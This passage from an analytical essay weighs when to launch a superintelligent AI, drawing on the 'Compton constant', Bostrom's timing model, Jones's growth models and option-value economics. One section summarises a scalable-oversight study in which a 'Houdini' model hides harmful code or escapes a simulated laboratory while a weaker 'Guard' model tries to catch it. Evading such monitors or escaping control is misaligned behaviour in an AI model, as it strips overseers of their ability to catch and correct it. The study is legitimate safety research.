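The evidence for this is poor. Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan gives one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high. There is better evidence that Compton took the danger seriously, since both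 Bethe and Teller remembered him doing so.

In 1976 Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The physicists could rely on well-tested theories of radiation and nuclear collisions, and use a pessimistic value for each unknown. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, so they cannot yet calculate a worst case this way.

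### A "Compton constant" for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose that researchers try to calculate such a figure anyway. They define the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told the Guardian, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also hopes that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure to act on the result.

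The paper starts from a common plan for controlling superintelligence, in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. To study one step of this plan, Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one game, for example, Houdini hides a harmful change in a computer program and Guard looks for it. Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If *G* is Guard's rating in the game and *H* is Houdini's, Guard's chance of winning is

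1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini wins about 9% of games.

The researchers then used a public ranking of chatbots to measure how skill at each game rises with general ability. From those trends they estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, using the number of intermediate steps that gave the best chance. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. The estimates were 51.7% for a game in which a judge decides between two debaters, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. Even the debate estimate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

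If we read these results as risks of losing control, they range from about 48% to 91%. Tegmark estimates 90% from similar calculations. But the study does not measure the danger of any real launch. The models acted hostile only because the researchers told them to, and in the escape game another language model decided whether the plan had worked. The calculation also assumes that the trends continue for stronger systems, and that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at the next more likely. Engels and colleagues call their settings simplified and want to repeat the work in more realistic ones. Their method can produce a Compton constant, but it has not yet produced a value that a laboratory should use.

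Their method does show how risk accumulates over repeated launches, which a single estimate hides. If each launch carries a 5% risk of losing control, a developer's chance of still being in control falls below one half after 14 launches. A laboratory that accepts a 5% risk once should therefore consider how many more times it expects to accept it.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

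P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

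The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so calculating the first term more carefully would make no practical difference.

Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. In 1954, weapons designers at Los Alamos, where physicists had also worked on the ignition question, expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

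Particle physicists later had to answer fears that their colliders might destroy the earth. One argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout history without harm. But the earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. A collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this gap in its safety case. They corrected for it and still found the risk to be tiny. A physicist discussing the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Probably no argument about new physics is reliable enough to support that number.

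Ord and colleagues accept the objection that an error could just as well have made the risk look too high. Correcting for possible error raises very small estimates, because almost any alternative is larger, and likewise lowers very large ones. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since no proof of safety is perfect. They reply that without a plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

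Most estimates of the risk from AI are already so high that a one in a thousand chance of error would barely change them. But arguments about AI are surely more likely than that to be wrong. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is 10% if it is. The corrected figure is about 3%. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 99% falls to about 72%. This correction should make anyone hesitate to act on a figure near 0% or 100%, though it doesn't show who is right.

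Developers can lower the chance that a safety case is wrong by finding independent arguments for it, all of which would have to fail for its conclusion to be false, and by having a separate team look for flaws. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a theory of rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones it predicts. AI may cause some of these smaller disasters. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If a theory badly mispredicted such events, its predictions about extinction would deserve less trust. Even a theory that predicted them well could fail for systems much more powerful than the ones that caused them.

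### Two ranges for the running example

From here on, the running example replaces the single figure of 5% with two probability ranges, a narrower one of 1% to 20% and a wider one of 0.4% to 50%. Both illustrate disagreement and are not estimates of the real danger. The narrower range contains both LEAP medians and the median and mean from the 2023 survey, although those questions describe different outcomes. The wider range still leaves out the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% and Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95%, so a laboratory that adopted it would already be taking a position in the dispute.

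If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, launching now is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of launching now |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 95.6 |
| 1% | 89 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 20% | −120 |
| 50% | −450 |

Launching now and never launching are worth the same when *p* is one in eleven, or about 9.1%. Both ranges include that value, so a laboratory that cannot narrow them needs a decision rule that doesn't require a single agreed probability.

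## Counting what is lost by waiting

So far the running example has compared launching now with never launching. A laboratory can also launch later, but with each year of delay, more of the people who would have benefited die before the system arrives. Bostrom measures both this loss and the danger of launching in expected years of life for people now alive, so he can compare them.

The threshold of about 97% in his yes-or-no model depends on success raising life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If success raised it only to 60, the threshold would fall to one third, and launching at any higher risk would lower life expectancy. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be two thirds.

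### Choosing a launch date

The yes-or-no model treats the danger as fixed. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces it year by year, and the question becomes how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀ exp(−*rt*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is then

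*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)]/*m*₁.

The first term is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

At the best date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers *E*(*t*). Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling the common factor leaves

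(*m*₀ + *r*) × *p*₀ exp(−*rt*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁,

and solving for *t* gives

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk falls 10% a year, launching now and waiting a year are equally good when the initial risk is about 19%. Another year of safety work then cuts the chance of a fatal launch by about 2 percentage points, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Since there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the launch would have killed that person anyway, the loss from waiting is also about 2 points.

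| Initial risk | Best wait | Life expectancy if launched now | Life expectancy after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1,330 years | 1,330 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 1,120 years | 1,121 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 700 years | 910 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 280 years | 818 years |

With a starting risk of 20%, waiting makes little difference. At 50%, it adds about 210 years to the average, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. In every case where waiting helps, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 19%, so a higher starting risk means a longer wait.

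If safety work reduces the risk as expected, anyone who reruns the paper's model each year will get a wait one year shorter each time. One commenter on the paper worried that the wait would stay the same and they would never launch, but that would happen only if safety work had not reduced the risk at all.

The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. At an initial risk of 50%, it is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 8.8 years at 5%, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and about one year at 99%. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting loses more lives than it saves, so people may as well launch while they are alive to benefit. The exception is a risk that starts above 97% and never falls, for which the best choice in the model is never to launch. At moderate speeds, each year of waiting still brings a worthwhile gain, but the gains take many years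 to add up. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough because most of the risk is soon removed.

### Patience, caution and priority to the worse off

Some people care less about a benefit the further off it is. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, which he adds to *m*₀ + *r* in the formula. A 3% rate lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it is 50%. Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring, but barely reduces the importance of the danger of dying soon.

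Better lives after the launch, by contrast, shorten the wait. With the same discount rate and an initial risk of 50%, the wait falls to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. It never falls below about 3.6 years, however good life becomes, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait rather than lengthening it, because impatient people dislike postponing the better life.

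Aversion to risk lengthens the best wait before launch. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, although the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. To capture this, Bostrom values a life of *x* discounted and quality-adjusted years at *x*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), where a higher *γ* means more aversion to risk. His middle value for *γ*, 0.26, comes from studies of how people value length of life. At that value, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is worth about 0.84 times as much as the life the person already has. If life after the launch is twice as good, Bostrom finds that this much risk aversion raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the initial risk is 50%, and from zero to 1.1 years when it is 20%.

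These are averages over people with very different prospects. At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait under the undiscounted formula is about 4 months for someone who expects to live another 10 years and nearly 13 years for someone who expects another 60. The old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worse off, therefore favours launching earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

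A different idea of who is worse off leads to the opposite conclusion. If about seventy years make a full life, and living much longer adds little, then the young have the most to lose and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people find extra years in old age unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not of how much anyone would value a tenth century of life.

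The prioritarian argument also depends on the poor and the sick sharing in the benefits, which several commenters doubt would happen. A small group that controlled the superintelligence could keep the treatments for itself or use its power to dominate everyone else.

### Does success mean centuries of life?

The waits are short because the assumed gain in life expectancy is large. If a successful launch added only 20 years and the risk still fell 10% a year, then by the same formula launching at once would be best only if the initial risk were below about 6%. The best wait would be almost 11 years for an initial risk of 20%, and between 19 and 20 years for one of 50%. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure some diseases but not ageing therefore has reason to wait much longer than the main results suggest.

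People might also live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the risk below which launching at once is best would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait at a 20% risk would grow from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. One commenter objects that he treats this as a variation on the model and never estimates how likely it is. Others ask why he leaves out cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Bostrom replies that better cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but that few people have taken up cryonics and technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow.

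The model's constant death rate is another weak point. By Bostrom's own count, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of a world population of about 8.2 billion, but the model assumes 2.5%. The higher rate gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but it places many deaths too early and so overstates the loss of life from a short delay. With the actual death rate, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would be several years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which limits how long the wait should be but does little to support the 19% figure.

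The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Commenters argue that some failures could be worse, such as permanent servitude under a machine or its owners, and that any real chance of this would be a reason to wait longer. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people may be able to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

### Whose interests count

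Bostrom's most consequential premise is that only people who already exist count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. He later summarized that paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

A small cut in extinction risk can outweigh a long delay because the future could be so large. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, each worth about the same. Launching a year late would then lose one billionth of the total. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save one hundredth of it in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

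On this view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first, rather than that individuals die in the meantime. Suppose the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1%. If we use this figure instead of the 2.5% death rate and ignore the tiny risk after launch, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen below 1%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this takes 29 years, compared with 8 months in the person-affecting version.

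Häggström thinks Bostrom was irresponsible to publish the first calculation and leave the second for later. He calls the result a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from certain premises. Bostrom's paper gives some support to both readings. He writes in the abstract that even high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", but in the conclusion that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

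Häggström also denies that expected years of life measure what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would react with disbelief rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

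Commenters similarly argue that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting only their own life-years leaves out both wishes. One commenter adds that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom answers that he treats the person-affecting view as one component of a more complex ethics, like one faction in a "moral parliament", and not as his view all things considered. He thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies. He also argues that governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. When a commenter cited climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste, he replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the present population and leave large debts to the next generation.

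Bostrom says that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for theirs. This covers only relatives who are already alive, so it does not answer Häggström's concern for later generations. On consent, Bostrom compares his work to advice for a patient, who still makes the final decision. An analysis of the options can be useful whoever ought to choose between them, but it leaves open whether the billions of other people who would face the risk have agreed to it.

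In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk in the yes-or-no model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A commenter points out that the model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

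Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He said it was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers match. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the timing model favours a launch while the risk is still 32%.

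Few people are purely selfish or purely impersonal, so the same commenter tested a position in between, in which people now alive would give up a tenth of their best attainable life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 20% case from the table, they would accept a wait of almost 11 years instead of 8 months, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Their life expectancy would still be about 1,009 years. The case for a quick launch thus depends on giving future people almost no weight, and most people probably give them more.

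### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones looks at the same choice through consumption, the goods and services people use. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year for as long as people run it, but carries a yearly chance of extinction. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

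*δ* × *v* < *g*.

In the United States, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, people should start, since 6 × 1% is less than 10%. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones calls this *γ*, the same symbol Bostrom uses for how fast extra years of life lose value. When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much as before if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

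| *γ* | Years of running AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side of the inequality starts at 12%, and people should not switch the AI on at any of these values. Jones made up both risks for illustration. He concludes that the answer depends heavily on *γ* and, when *γ* is 1, also on the yearly risk.

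He uses his second model to work out how large a one-time risk people should accept in exchange for permanently faster growth. In some versions, the death rate also halves, from 1% to 0.5% a year, and in some, a "singularity" delivers infinite consumption at once.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
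| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the value of consumption has an upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because, as Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides, each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Both arguments for accepting a large risk depend mainly on the hope that AI will keep people alive, and anyone who doubts that it will should accept a risk of only a few per cent.

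Jones also tests what happens if people in the future count for more. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not reduce deaths, but rises from 30% to 91% if it halves them. The second result looks like the reverse of *Astronomical Waste*. The acceptable risk rises because every later generation would also live longer, and because the only alternative in the model is never to use AI. If people could wait for a safer version, later generations could have the longer lives without anyone accepting a 91% risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and that his model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

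Houlden (2024), an extension of Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, assumes the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, so switching AI off no longer means stagnation. In the case this affects most, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also examines a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value fairly slowly and either people discount the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut. The largest gain from pausing is about 3.3% of the value of the future, and the largest loss is about 0.4%. In Houlden's first results, the best length of pause was mostly zero, but a correction to the code in August 2025 revealed pauses that the original table had missed.

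Spending money is another way to reduce the risk. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger, even if future generations count for nothing. Such spending could make the risk fall faster (a higher *r* in Bostrom's terms). If the risk fell by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait at an initial risk of 50% would shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9.

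### What a year of safety work buys

But nobody has measured *r*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model's figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed for 18 months.

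In Gan's main policy, the laboratory devotes itself to safety first and then follows its original development path. Because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow that path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and can use the rest for safety or customers. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, about 7.5 months devoted to safety is enough to keep the danger near 1% a month or lower, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. If the research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, customers lose 13% under a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains. If productivity is below 57% of what those judgments imply, no policy can keep the danger within the limit without delaying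 development by more than a year.

Gan's model also includes the harm that AI systems already in use can do while the laboratory pauses to work on safety. Bostrom's basic timing model omits this harm.

The running example can now put a price on delay. Suppose each year of waiting takes 2.5 units off the value of a safe launch, in line with Bostrom's death rate, and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. At an initial risk of 5%, launching now is worth 45 units. After one year the risk is 4.5% and the launch is worth

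(0.955 × 97.5) − (0.045 × 1,000) ≈ 48.

Waiting remains worthwhile for about eight years, by which point the launch is worth almost 57 units. Under Bostrom's timing model, launching at once is best from the same 5%, because the only loss included for a catastrophe is the lives that people now have and might gain. In the running example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times as large as the benefit of success.

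At an initial risk of 1%, waiting a year lowers the expected value from 89 units to just under 88, so the laboratory should launch now. At 20%, it should wait about 21 years, which turns an expected loss of 120 units into a gain of about 25, provided safety research can keep up the same pace throughout. The narrower range of 1% to 20% therefore supports anything from no delay to a delay of 21 years.

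## Valuing delay as a way to learn

In the timing models, waiting helps because safety research makes the system less dangerous. Waiting can also help because the laboratory learns how dangerous the system already is. After a year of tests, it might revise its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 1%, or to 30%. If it had not yet launched the system, it could launch at 1% and hold back at 30%.

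### Option value

Economists first put a value on this kind of waiting in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined a society that can build on a natural area now or later and does not yet know how much people will come to value the area as it is. If the society waits, it can still build later, but once it builds, it cannot bring the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a society indifferent to risk should build less at first than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Claude Henry reached much the same result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that anyone who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

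Economists now call this gain quasi-option value. It is the difference between waiting with the prospect of learning something and waiting without it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck asked a slightly different question about companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), which became the standard account of real options. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and immediately starts making one widget a year, for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600. A company that waits a year gives up the first $200 sale but can avoid building if the price falls. That plan is worth $773 today, so the option to wait is worth $173.

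Arrow and Fisher's measure, quasi-option value, compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning. It is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore new information, and it can be positive even when acting now is best. Dixit and Pindyck instead compare waiting with acting now. Only their comparison shows whether to wait, because it also includes what is lost by waiting.

### A year of testing at 5% risk

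Suppose that a year's delay cuts the value of a safe launch in the running example from 100 units to 90. That is four times the yearly loss assumed for the timing calculation, so the example is hard on waiting. Suppose too that nobody makes the system any safer during the year, so that whatever the laboratory gains must come from learning. Without a test, it simply launches a year late:

(0.95 × 90) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 35.5.

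Launching now is worth 45, so a year of waiting for nothing costs 9.5 units.

Now give the laboratory an imperfect test. It wrongly fails 10% of safe systems and misses 20% of unsafe ones, and the laboratory launches only on a pass. A safe system then reaches the public 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A system that fails stays on the shelf and counts as 0. Waiting is now worth

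(0.95 × 0.9 × 90) − (0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000) = 76.95 − 10 = 66.95.

The quasi-option value is 66.95 − 35.5 = 31.45 units. Delay loses 9.5 units, so waiting leaves the laboratory 21.95 units better off than launching now. This net gain is the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense.

The test splits one estimate of the chance of catastrophe into two. About 86.5% of systems pass, and among those the chance is 1.2%. Among the systems that fail, it is nearly 30%. Most of the systems that fail are safe, and the laboratory loses the use of those, but launching a system with a 30% chance of catastrophe would be far worse.

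Waiting a year would still be worthwhile with a much poorer test. If the test misses a share *m* of unsafe systems, waiting is worth 76.95 − 50*m*, which falls to 45, the value of launching now, when *m* is about 64%. At this level of risk, a test that catches just over a third of unsafe systems is therefore good enough. Alternatively, the test could fail up to 36% of safe systems, instead of 10%, before launching now became the better choice.

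### When waiting teaches too little

The result depends heavily on the risk the laboratory starts from. The table uses the original test, and never launching still counts as 0.

| Chance of catastrophe | Launch now | Wait a year, no test | Wait a year, launch only on a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| 2% | 78 | 68.2 | 75.4 |
| 5% | 45 | 35.5 | 66.95 |
| 20% | −120 | −128 | 24.8 |
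| 50% | −450 | −455 | −59.5 |

The test is useless if the initial risk of catastrophe is 1%, because the laboratory would launch whatever the result. Even a system that failed would have only a 7.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and launching a year late is worthwhile at any risk below about 8.3%. The test is also useless if the initial risk is 50%, because even a system that passed would have an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the laboratory should not launch it. The result can change the decision only if the initial risk is between about 1.1% and 29%, and waiting a year for it is better than launching now only if that risk is at least about 2.3%.

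A test result may also fail to change the decision because the people in charge have already made up their minds. Executives who have announced a launch date, or legislators who will never lift a ban, gain nothing from a better test. Bostrom calls it crucial that decision-makers are willing and able to act on what tests reveal. OpenAI was willing and able to do so at least once, when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

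What the laboratory learns must also still apply when it acts. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a pilot project is worthwhile if it builds skills that remain useful after the next change of AI model. If few would, the company may do better to wait. Similarly, a laboratory that spends a year testing one system and then replaces it with a very different one may learn little about the system it launches.

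The argument for waiting fails if people can learn about a danger only by using the system. Sam Altman takes roughly this view. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), he accepts that the risks are real but says the only way to deal with them properly is to "ship product and learn". Economists have modelled both the case where people can learn without using the system and the case where they can't, and they come to opposite recommendations.

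### Learning from time or from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the case for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

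Society learns simply by watching the clock. Let *μ*₀ be the initial probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would strike if so. After *t* years without one, the probability has fallen to

*μ* = *μ*₀ exp(−*λt*) / [*μ*₀ exp(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀].

*η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once its extra output this year exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* times the loss from being stuck with it. Since that loss differs between sectors, the least dangerous ones should adopt first and the others follow as *μ* falls.

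In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Output grows by 2% a year under the old technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if output grows by 2.6% a year under the new technology, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging and places more of the technology's value in the far future, where a short delay barely reduces it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

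These long delays depend a good deal on the chosen figures. Because a disaster is expected to take 20 years to appear, the estimated risk falls slowly. By the formula above, an initial 20% risk is still 8% after 20 years without a disaster. The new technology also starts out no more productive than the old, so sectors lose little by waiting at first. And the model works only if the discount rate, here 4%, is higher than the growth rate, which rules out the 10% growth that Jones considers unless people discount the future much more steeply.

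Acemoglu and Lensman's most questionable assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They defend it as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave learning through early adoption for later work.

Gans (2024) models that case over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, does damage *d*, which exceeds *b*. Nobody knows at the start whether AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing without adoption.

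Suppose that the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, *μ*, is below one third. Now let it learn from use and abandon AI freely if the news is bad. Full adoption is then worth

1 − 3*μ* + 0.9 × (1 − *μ*) = 1.9 − 3.9*μ*,

which is positive for any *μ* up to 49%. A society that expects to lose in the first period should go ahead anyway, because it will stop if AI proves harmful and keep the benefits if it does not. (The January 2024 version of the paper prints the general formula for this threshold with a wrong sign, which makes it too high, but the conclusion stands.)

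If society cannot reverse adoption, the results from the same figures are more mixed. Full adoption at once is best only if *μ* is below about 21%. At 30%, society should adopt AI in about 59% of the economy and wait for news, although it would adopt fully if it had no chance to learn. At 35%, it should try AI in about 46% of the economy, although without learning it would not adopt at all. Gans compares these results with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can discover harm without adopting anything. In the table, an optimist is someone who, before learning more, expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

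| How society learns | Effect on early adoption if reversible | Effect if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Speeds it up | Slows optimists, speeds up some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | None | Slows optimists, leaves pessimists unchanged |

The two papers therefore disagree about how people learn about AI's dangers, and the answer may differ from one danger to another. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as with drugs or building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A trial might show that a chatbot makes schoolwork harder to assess and demotivates students, but miss the new ways of learning that appear once everyone has a chatbot. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change behaviour on a large scale once released.

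Neither model fits extinction, because both assume that people will still be there to act on what they learn. Gans considers lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, learning from use has no value. It helps with catastrophic risk only to the extent that dangerous systems first cause smaller failures that people survive. The share of dangerous systems that do so is unknown, and the same share determined whether a launch in stages was worthwhile.

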